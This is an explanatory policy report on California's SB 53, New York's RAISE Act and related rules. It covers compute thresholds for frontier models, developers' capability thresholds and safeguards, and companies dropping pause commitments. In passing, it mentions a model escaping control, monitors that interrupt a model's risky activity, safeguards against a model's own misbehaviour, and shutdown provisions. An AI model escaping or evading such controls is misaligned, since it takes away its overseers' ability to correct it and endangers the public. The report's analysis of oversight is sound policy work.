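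The words "intends to use" also make a company a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations, perhaps months before the run reaches that total.

### When the best models fall below the line

The compute test is meant to identify the most capable models. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had exceeded its threshold. Brookings put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would mean that no model met it. This contradicts Brookings's own estimate of five to eight covered companies, because a company must have at least begun training a frontier model to be covered.

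Most commentators expected the number to rise quickly. JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings, cites a projection that if current trends continued, about 30 models would be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities (also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Many of the models had used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

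Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. SB 53 counts both stages, so Anthropic's number would prove little if it covered only the first. backslashN also reports a clarification on Twitter that it includes the later stages. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois.

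Anthropic itself is still covered. The definition of a frontier developer refers to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and Kaplan said "most" models, not all. The gap opens one level down, because SB 53 attaches its duties to particular models. For a Claude model below the line, the act does not require Anthropic to:

- apply its mandated framework to the model;
- publish a transparency report when it releases the model;
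- include the model in its confidential summaries about internal use;
- report a critical safety incident, even if the model escapes control and someone dies.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also refers to a developer's "frontier models", so it might not cover a lie about a smaller model. Anthropic can still meet all of these requirements for its smaller models, and it published safety reports on its models long before any law required them. But for the smaller models the practice is voluntary again, which SB 53 was meant to change.

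#### How the count works

Kaplan did not say which models were below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 through 4.8 used less. If he is right, the act still covers the models that most need it, at least for now.

Nesov's revised guess is that Opus 4 uses about 450 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 60 tokens per parameter. That comes to 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training. The following table starts from that figure, and its later steps are invented to show how a developer would keep a running total of operations.

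| Step | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training | 7.3 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | No |
| First update | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Second update | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| New model, trained from scratch with better methods | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |

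The second update triggers the framework, the transparency report and the other requirements, even though it might be barely better than the first. Because the count starts again from zero for the new model, that model triggers none of them, even though it might be much stronger than anything before it.

A developer could exploit this by starting a new model whenever an old one approached the threshold, but deliberate evasion seems unlikely because it would be expensive and would only avoid some paperwork. The bigger worry is that companies will fall below the threshold as their training becomes more efficient. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 let developers get about three times as much out of the same computation. If Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, Anthropic could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26, and one more improvement would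 put that model outside the statute.

SB 53 is also unclear about models trained on other models' output. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses that model's answers to train a small one with 3 × 10^25. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability, but the developer has not modified the large model, so the text gives no obvious reason to count the large model's training toward the small model's total. European law is broader here, since a recital to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

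The projection of 200 models could still be right. Growing budgets can push more models over the threshold while better methods bring dangerous abilities to models below it. A regulator that tracked only the number of models over the threshold would think its coverage was improving.

### Europe's lower line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is exceptionally safe for its size.

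This makes Kaplan's disclosure much less troubling in Europe. A model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 operations falls below California's threshold but is about seven times the EU's. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both places, so EU law may be the only law that makes the framework binding for many Claude models.

The EU's lower threshold also covers companies that the American statutes miss. Mistral AI is the best example of a developer that may owe its first framework to a mandate. It was not on METR's list but has signed the EU Code. Outside estimates put one of its 2024 models, Mistral Large 2, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a signatory with a model that size must give the AI Office a complete framework. Outsiders may be unable to compare Mistral's framework with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, because the Code requires at most a public summary.

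| Company | Published framework by December 2025? | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral AI, IBM | No | Signed |

IBM's signature probably changes little, since the Safety and Security chapter applies only to companies with a model that poses systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, but it is the one that requires a framework. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, but no European text requires it to write a framework with the Code's contents.

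Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Few companies will reach that threshold, and removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that computation.

### California's annual review

The California Legislature expected the definitions to go out of date, so it ordered the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register, lists no end date for this duty. Carnegie's Singer and colleagues say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

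For its first review, the department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, and its report is due four weeks after the disclosure. Staff can still take the new figures into account, because the act requires them to assess recent evidence. But they may have done most of the work assuming that the strongest models were all above the threshold.

The California Department of Technology has to weigh considerations, some of which conflict. Its definitions should be simple, outsiders should be able to check them, and a company should be able to tell before training begins whether the law covers it. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that suits the purposes of SB 53.

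Computation does well on the first of these because a company has to plan its training run in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, estimated that the first stage of training for the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he now thinks that figure was about four times too high. An official relying on public estimates would have made the same mistake and concluded that the act covered models it did not.

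A test based on ability would be closer to what legislators care about, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Kaplan discusses an intermediate measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability by the time they reach customers.

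The department could also recommend lowering the threshold to 10^25, as in Europe. That would cover most of the missing models, along with some that are no longer near the frontier. A narrower change would keep the current threshold for deciding which companies the law covers, but apply the duties to any of their models that are about as capable as their largest ones. Anthropic would have to include the smaller Claude models, while a start-up with one modest model would be unaffected. Someone would still have to define "about as capable", but could base the definition on tests the companies already run.

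The department can recommend changes to the definitions but cannot make them itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, legislators removed that power and replaced it with the yearly report. Legislators would therefore have to pass a new bill to change the definitions. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the threshold would be more than two years old.

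Governor Newsom of California may want to move further and faster. In November 2026, he published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If legislators took that phrase literally, Apple and IBM would have duties for the first time, as would every small developer that the revenue test now exempts.

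## Who decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are enough?

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a large developer that has tested a new frontier model decides whether the model can do anything dangerous enough to need special precautions and, if so, whether the precautions are good enough. The statutes require the developer to publish how it makes both decisions and to follow what it published.

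### What the statutes ask for

Three of the ten subjects in the California Business and Professions Code bear on these decisions. A framework must describe how the developer approaches:

- defining and assessing "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations, the statutory word for safeguards, based on the results of those assessments;
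- reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The code doesn't set a threshold for what a model must be able to do before the developer has to act, so the developer's own thresholds apply. It also doesn't require any particular safeguard, such as refusal training, monitoring or limits on who can use a model. The closest it comes to a standard is "adequacy", but the developer reviews adequacy itself, and the code doesn't say how much risk adequate safeguards may leave. The New York State Senate bill repeats the provisions on thresholds, safeguards and adequacy almost word for word. Illinois adds an auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its framework.

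*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and New York's law includes a similar finding. These findings explain why legislators passed the laws, but they don't create a legal duty. Someone injured by a model might still sue its developer for negligence, because the statutes leave other law in place. A jury could then decide whether the safeguards had been good enough, but only after the harm had occurred.

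An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes amendments that would have required each developer to state what it would do when a model reached each of the developer's thresholds. The developer would also have had to disclose in its transparency reports whether a model had reached a threshold, and to explain why it decided to deploy the model. Reaching a threshold for the first time would have counted as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

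The enacted statute, which took shape in Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025, contains none of those requirements, according to *SB 53*, a later analysis of the bill by the California Legislature. Even the July draft let developers choose their own thresholds. Under its reporting rule, the state would have learned about dangerous models early, but developers would also have had a reason to set their thresholds high.

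### Why 50 deaths is not a capability threshold

The figures in the definition of catastrophic risk, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, describe the harm an incident could do. They differ from the capability thresholds in a framework, which describe what a model can do and can therefore be tested before anything has gone wrong. To estimate the risk of harm from a test result, a developer has to make assumptions that the statutes don't specify.

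Suppose tests suggest that a model raises a novice's chance of making a working biological weapon from 1% to 3%. If ten novices try each year, the model adds one successful attack every five years on average. If only one tries every ten years, it adds one every 500 years. The definition covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. One extra attack every five years surely qualifies, but one every 500 years might not, so whether the model is covered can depend on the developer's guess about how many people will try.

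Safeguards raise the same problem. If the developer adds a filter that blocks the model's help in 19 attempts out of 20, the higher estimate falls from one extra attack every five years to one every hundred years. A cautious developer might consider that risk unacceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands. Another might release the model, and the Attorney General would have no statutory limit to cite against that decision.

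The July draft defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do such things as give expert-level help with a weapon. The enacted definition refers instead to an incident in which the model is "doing" one of the listed things. The act keeps the phrase "expert-level assistance" but sets no test for it, and a model's ability to provide such assistance does not trigger any legally required safeguard.

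The statutory numbers still matter, because a developer's thresholds are supposed to identify models that could cause harm on that scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold set for harm that large could miss a model that helps someone kill 200 people. This doesn't show that OpenAI is violating the law, since it has a separate framework for SB 53 and notes that its safety measures also address many smaller harms. But a company that copied such thresholds into its mandated framework might miss some of the risks the statute covers.

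### Where three companies set their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks in three voluntary frameworks.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering without a human | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
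| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

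All three companies worry about models that let less capable people do what once took experts, but OpenAI and Anthropic measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model released today could add more risk by OpenAI's measure than by Anthropic's, because 2023 chatbots already offered some of the same help.

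The definitions also don't specify how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3%, one company could call that a tripling and another could call it an increase of two percentage points. Each developer must decide how much help meets the definition when it designs its tests or interprets the results.

The safeguards also differ. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at its High level, and protections against misuse before release. For models with High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against the models' own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's protections for known biological and chemical weapons include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

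Senior staff make the final decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the process. That gives several people a chance to object, but they all have responsibilities to the company that wants to release the model.

### One test result under several frameworks

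In a hypothetical test, a developer has its model attack a simulated company network with reasonably good defences. The model takes control of the network in six out of ten attempts, without human help and using only security flaws that were already known. Each attempt costs $2,000, so ten cost $20,000 and each success costs about $3,300. A team of human professionals would charge $15,000 for the same result, about 4.5 times as much.

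A model that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of 4.5 would clearly fall short of Google's older cyber threshold. That threshold required a reduction of "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least a factor of ten, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the company's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Document | Has the model reached a threshold? | What follows |
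|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably High, but not Critical | Stronger security, protections against misuse before release, and safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Google's 2025 cyber threshold | No | Perhaps an early warning that a later version could reach it |
| Anthropic's RSP | It has no cyber threshold | Nothing under this policy; the company's mandated framework has its own tiers |
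| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | They have no thresholds | The developer must do what its own framework requires and summarise its assessment when it releases the model |

Three developers could therefore get this result, respond in three different ways and all comply with SB 53. A developer that had adopted OpenAI's threshold in its mandated framework would break the law if it released the model without the extra safeguards. If it had chosen Google's older threshold instead, it could release the same model with no additional safeguards.

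A model can also cross a precise threshold without getting any better at hacking. If computing became cheaper and each attempt cost $900, a successful attack would cost $1,500, exactly a tenth of the human price, and the model would cross Google's older threshold. That may be sensible, since cheap attacks are more dangerous than expensive ones, but the developer would notice only if it kept recalculating the cost after release. Google DeepMind's later wording about expected harm avoids the fixed ratio but requires more guesswork.

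### When a model reaches a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its threshold for Critical cyber capability. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

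OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the company had to set the standard when it already had the model. It introduced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and monitors that could interrupt risky activity, including during training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

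Engineers can design better safeguards once they know what a model can do, which is a reason to wait before defining them. But a company that has already paid to train a model, and expects to earn a lot from it, has a strong incentive to conclude that affordable safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI had defined the Critical safeguards in 2025, outsiders could have compared them with what it did in 2026.

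Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement can go into such a decision. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers either an observed or an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a document concluding that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain".

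Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading, but an outsider would struggle to verify either. Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Several promises in the RSP depend on that judgement.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to announce in August that Astra might have reached a threshold. The bill's July 2025 draft would have required a report to the Attorney General once Astra reached the threshold. The enacted law lets a developer wait until it releases the model and then include the result in its transparency report. If the developer uses the model internally first, the state may learn the result earlier from a confidential summary, but the public will not.

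### Would a threshold that no model could reach comply?

A developer that wanted to avoid safeguards could set its thresholds absurdly high. Suppose its framework requires extra protections only if a model designs, manufactures and releases a new pandemic virus, without human help, in ten consecutive trials. No company would run such a trial, so no model could reach the threshold.

The developer could argue that it had complied, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses, and it had described one. The act doesn't limit how high a threshold can be, and the legislators who considered the bill knew that it prescribed no particular standards.

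The better argument is that this framework does not satisfy SB 53. The developer must use its thresholds "to identify and assess" whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it cannot do that with a threshold that no model can reach. The framework's safeguards would also never apply, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate risk. Since courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, a judge would have good reason to reject the document. The developer might also have made a misleading statement if it told the public that its thresholds kept catastrophic risk under control.

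A threshold that is too high but reachable would be much harder to challenge. A developer might apply safeguards only when a model raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points, even though most outside experts would choose five. Some model could eventually reach 30, so the threshold still identifies something, and the act gives a judge no basis for preferring five. A demanding threshold also isn't necessarily a sham. Anthropic's research threshold required the pace of AI progress to double, and the company concluded that it had met the threshold about four months after publishing the current wording.

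### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much twelve safety frameworks commit companies to doing. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

Their ideal framework begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. Aircraft regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The company then chooses a measurable sign that risk is rising, such as a model's score on a weapons test, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they block. It decides in advance how well the safeguards must work at a given level of risk. For instance, if the model scores above a certain level,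 the safeguards must block at least 99% of dangerous requests. The company should also explain why meeting that safeguard target keeps the risk within its tolerance.

The frameworks scored poorly against that ideal. The median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

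| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The median is far below the ceiling, so most companies could probably improve a lot by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, where methods from other industries transfer fairly easily. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. The ceiling for analysing risks is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

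Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* also notes the lack of quantitative thresholds. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their chosen categories. For loss of control, they usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

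Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether it was a good one, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. Scoring a document against 65 criteria involves subjective judgement, and the researchers also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

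It concludes that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account. A company can use a phrase such as "as appropriate" internally if its staff share an understanding of what is appropriate, but an Attorney General who has to prove a violation does not have that understanding.

### The safeguard duty that New York repealed

New York briefly adopted a different approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. The State Assembly's first version of the bill already contained this wording. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain conduct by a model acting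 with limited human intervention. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

The duty named no particular safeguard, so a developer could still choose its own methods, but a court could decide that they were not good enough. Courts make similar decisions in negligence cases, sometimes using a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under that formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

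The earlier filter example shows how this could work. With ten attempts a year, the filter leaves a risk of one extra attack every hundred years. If each attack would do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose a second filter costs $5 million a year and stops nine in ten of the remaining attacks. It would prevent $9 million of expected loss a year, so refusing to install it would probably be unreasonable. But if there were only one attempt every ten years, the second filter would prevent just $90,000 of expected loss a year, and refusing to install it would look reasonable.

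A court would therefore need the same uncertain estimates as a developer. Experts could disagree about them by a factor of 100, and a developer would not know before a release whether a judge would later agree with its estimate. But the developer would have to defend its estimates to someone who did not work for it.

The amending bill that became law in March 2026 removed the duty, along with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. No court had interpreted "appropriate safeguards" by then.

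State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the Senate version of that amending bill, proposed stronger rules two months later. His bill, S10456, would require New York's new AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult developers, academics, civil society and the Attorney General, and consider industry practice and other governments' rules. It would review the standards every year to account for new science and recent incidents.

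Under the bill, developers would know the minimum before they release a model, which they didn't under the repealed duty. The bill would also fill a gap in the office's rulemaking power, which doesn't clearly allow it to reject a threshold or demand a stronger safeguard. The bill doesn't set a minimum, so its effect would depend on how strict the office chose to be.

S10456 went to the New York Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology in May. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative session ends, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. California may consider something similar, since Governor Newsom's November recommendations include baseline standards for AI companies.

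### Tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU Code lets developers choose their own thresholds but specifies much more about what a threshold must look like. A signatory must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including one above the model's current level. It can use other criteria if such tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks the Code always covers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

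The signatory must also outline the safeguards each tier will require, explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. The safeguards must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand people trying to defeat them.

When the signatory applies its criteria, it has to leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. Suppose its cyber tier starts at a 70% success rate in simulated attacks, and its model succeeds in 60%. If the testers had only a week, and previous models gained 15 percentage points once outsiders learned to use them well, the signatory should still treat the model as having reached the tier.

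A signatory could satisfy the rule requiring a tier above the model's current level by setting a threshold that no model could reach. But it would also have to justify how that tier keeps risk acceptable, and it could not do so honestly. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so California's Attorney General would have to base the argument against such a threshold on the act's purpose and definitions.

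The Code does not define "acceptable" with a number either, so two signatories could choose different tiers for the same risk and defend both. The developer makes the initial decision in Europe too, but the AI Office sees the developer's reasons and can order corrective measures under the AI Act if the company has not mitigated its risks adequately.

### Should developers set their own standards?

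The strongest reason to let developers decide is that the science changes quickly. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to show that a model would stay below a capability threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. A year later, the company admitted that its methods could not predict this with confidence. It had also replaced the tasks it originally chose for testing autonomy. If California had copied that policy into a statute in 2023, developers would have been legally required to use outdated tests and meet a standard that nobody could reliably measure.

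Thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of the company's thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

The Assembly committee quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the resulting dilemma: early rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease that dilemma, because the disclosures it requires can inform later rules. If companies try different thresholds and publish the results, legislators may learn which ones work. But the disclosures must be detailed enough to compare, and the statute also leaves much of that detail to developers.

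Critics can reply that a developer has too much at stake to judge itself. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts whatever risk its rivals already create, they can all lower their standards together without any appearing reckless.

Anthropic warns in its own policy that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic might benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but the three responses to the same cyber test show that it is right about differing standards.

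Uncertain science is a good reason to keep specific tests and percentages out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to deny outsiders the power to reject a company's bad choices. New York's repealed duty and the EU Code both let methods change while allowing an outsider to decide that a safeguard was inadequate.

Outside judgement also has drawbacks. A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies it regulates can usually pay them more. The regulator may also approve a weak standard, which developers could cite as proof that they had done enough. S10456's annual review would help with outdated standards only if the office had the expertise to recognise them.

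## Why do the US statutes contain no commitment to pause or halt development?

A developer that finds its safeguards inadequate can hold the model back, stop training, or carry on. The statutes of California, New York and Illinois let it carry on unless its own framework forbids it. The ten subjects that a framework must cover do not include the conditions under which the developer would stop, although most voluntary frameworks stated those conditions.

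Legislators in both California and New York passed stronger bills that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Governor Hochul signed New York's only on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

### What the companies had promised

When Anthropic introduced its first policy in 2023, it said that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, was firmer and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. By May 2025, Anthropic summarized the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that kept the risk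 acceptable.

The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version onwards, it could lower its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was much broader, because a rival only had to be careless for it to apply. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

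The table compares Anthropic's old promise with three others.

| Document | When the company must stop | What it must stop | Exception if competitors go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, versions 1.0 to 2.2 (September 2023 to February 2026) | It lacks the safeguards that the model's safety level requires | Training or deployment | Yes, and broader from version 2.0 |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No safeguards can keep the risk below the company's own thresholds | Development and deployment | None |
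| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High: safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would be enough | High: deployment. Critical: further development | Yes, if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and meets other conditions |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A model has reached a threshold and the company's governance body has not accepted the remaining risk | Mainly release | Partly, because the company may adopt some measures only if others do |

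The Seoul promise has the broadest wording. In the text held by AGORA, companies agree to continue developing a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If safeguards cannot keep the risk that low, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds. According to the UK government, companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments, only "as appropriate".

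All four promises also let the company decide whether it has met the condition for stopping, so it never has to pause unless it concludes that it has.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, mainly because it did not want to stop alone while less careful companies carried on. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

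It also argued that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would mean costly safeguards or a pause. If a test gave a borderline result and a pause would cost $50 million, staff would be under pressure to rerun the test or find a flaw in it. A law that tied a compulsory halt to the developer's own finding would have the same weakness, unless somebody else could check the finding.

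Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now makes weaker promises and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its remaining unconditional promises.

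Williams and Freund see three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case, by its own account, it would have lost the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they also think that dropping the promise gave up a credible way to warn governments. A pause would have been credible because it required a real sacrifice, and governments will not react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases the model anyway.

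Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund reply that if stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for rules that make every company stop. Two state legislatures had already tried to write such rules.

### What SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have stopped

SB 1047 would have applied before training began. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, lists the provisions that could have halted a model:

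- The developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and every modified copy under the developer's control.
- It had to write a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would do so.
- It could not use the model commercially or publicly, or let others do so, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon.
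- The Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of the model's weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety.
- Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training run.

The second provision is close to a mandatory pause commitment. It would have let each developer set its own conditions for a shutdown but required the developer to put them in writing.

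The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before the committee considered it. Critics sometimes missed the bill's limits. The committee stressed that a developer would have to shut down only the copies it controlled, so a model that people had already downloaded would not contain a kill switch. It also said that the ban on risky models would apply only "in extreme cases".

New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would not have stopped a training run, but it defined deployment to include the company's own use of a model. It made exceptions for training or developing that model and for evaluating frontier models. These exceptions did not clearly cover using one model to build the next, so the rule might have applied to automated AI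 research.

Both bills would also have allowed much larger fines than the current laws do. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. For a developer that had spent $140 million on computing power for a single frontier model, the June version of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. The RAISE Act as introduced would have allowed $7 million and $21 million, and a court could also have ordered the developer to stop.

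The deployment ban lasted about three months in New York law, until the amendments of March 2026 removed it along with the safeguard duty.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom emphasised that the evidence behind the bill was weak. In the passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and needed "proactive guardrails", but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

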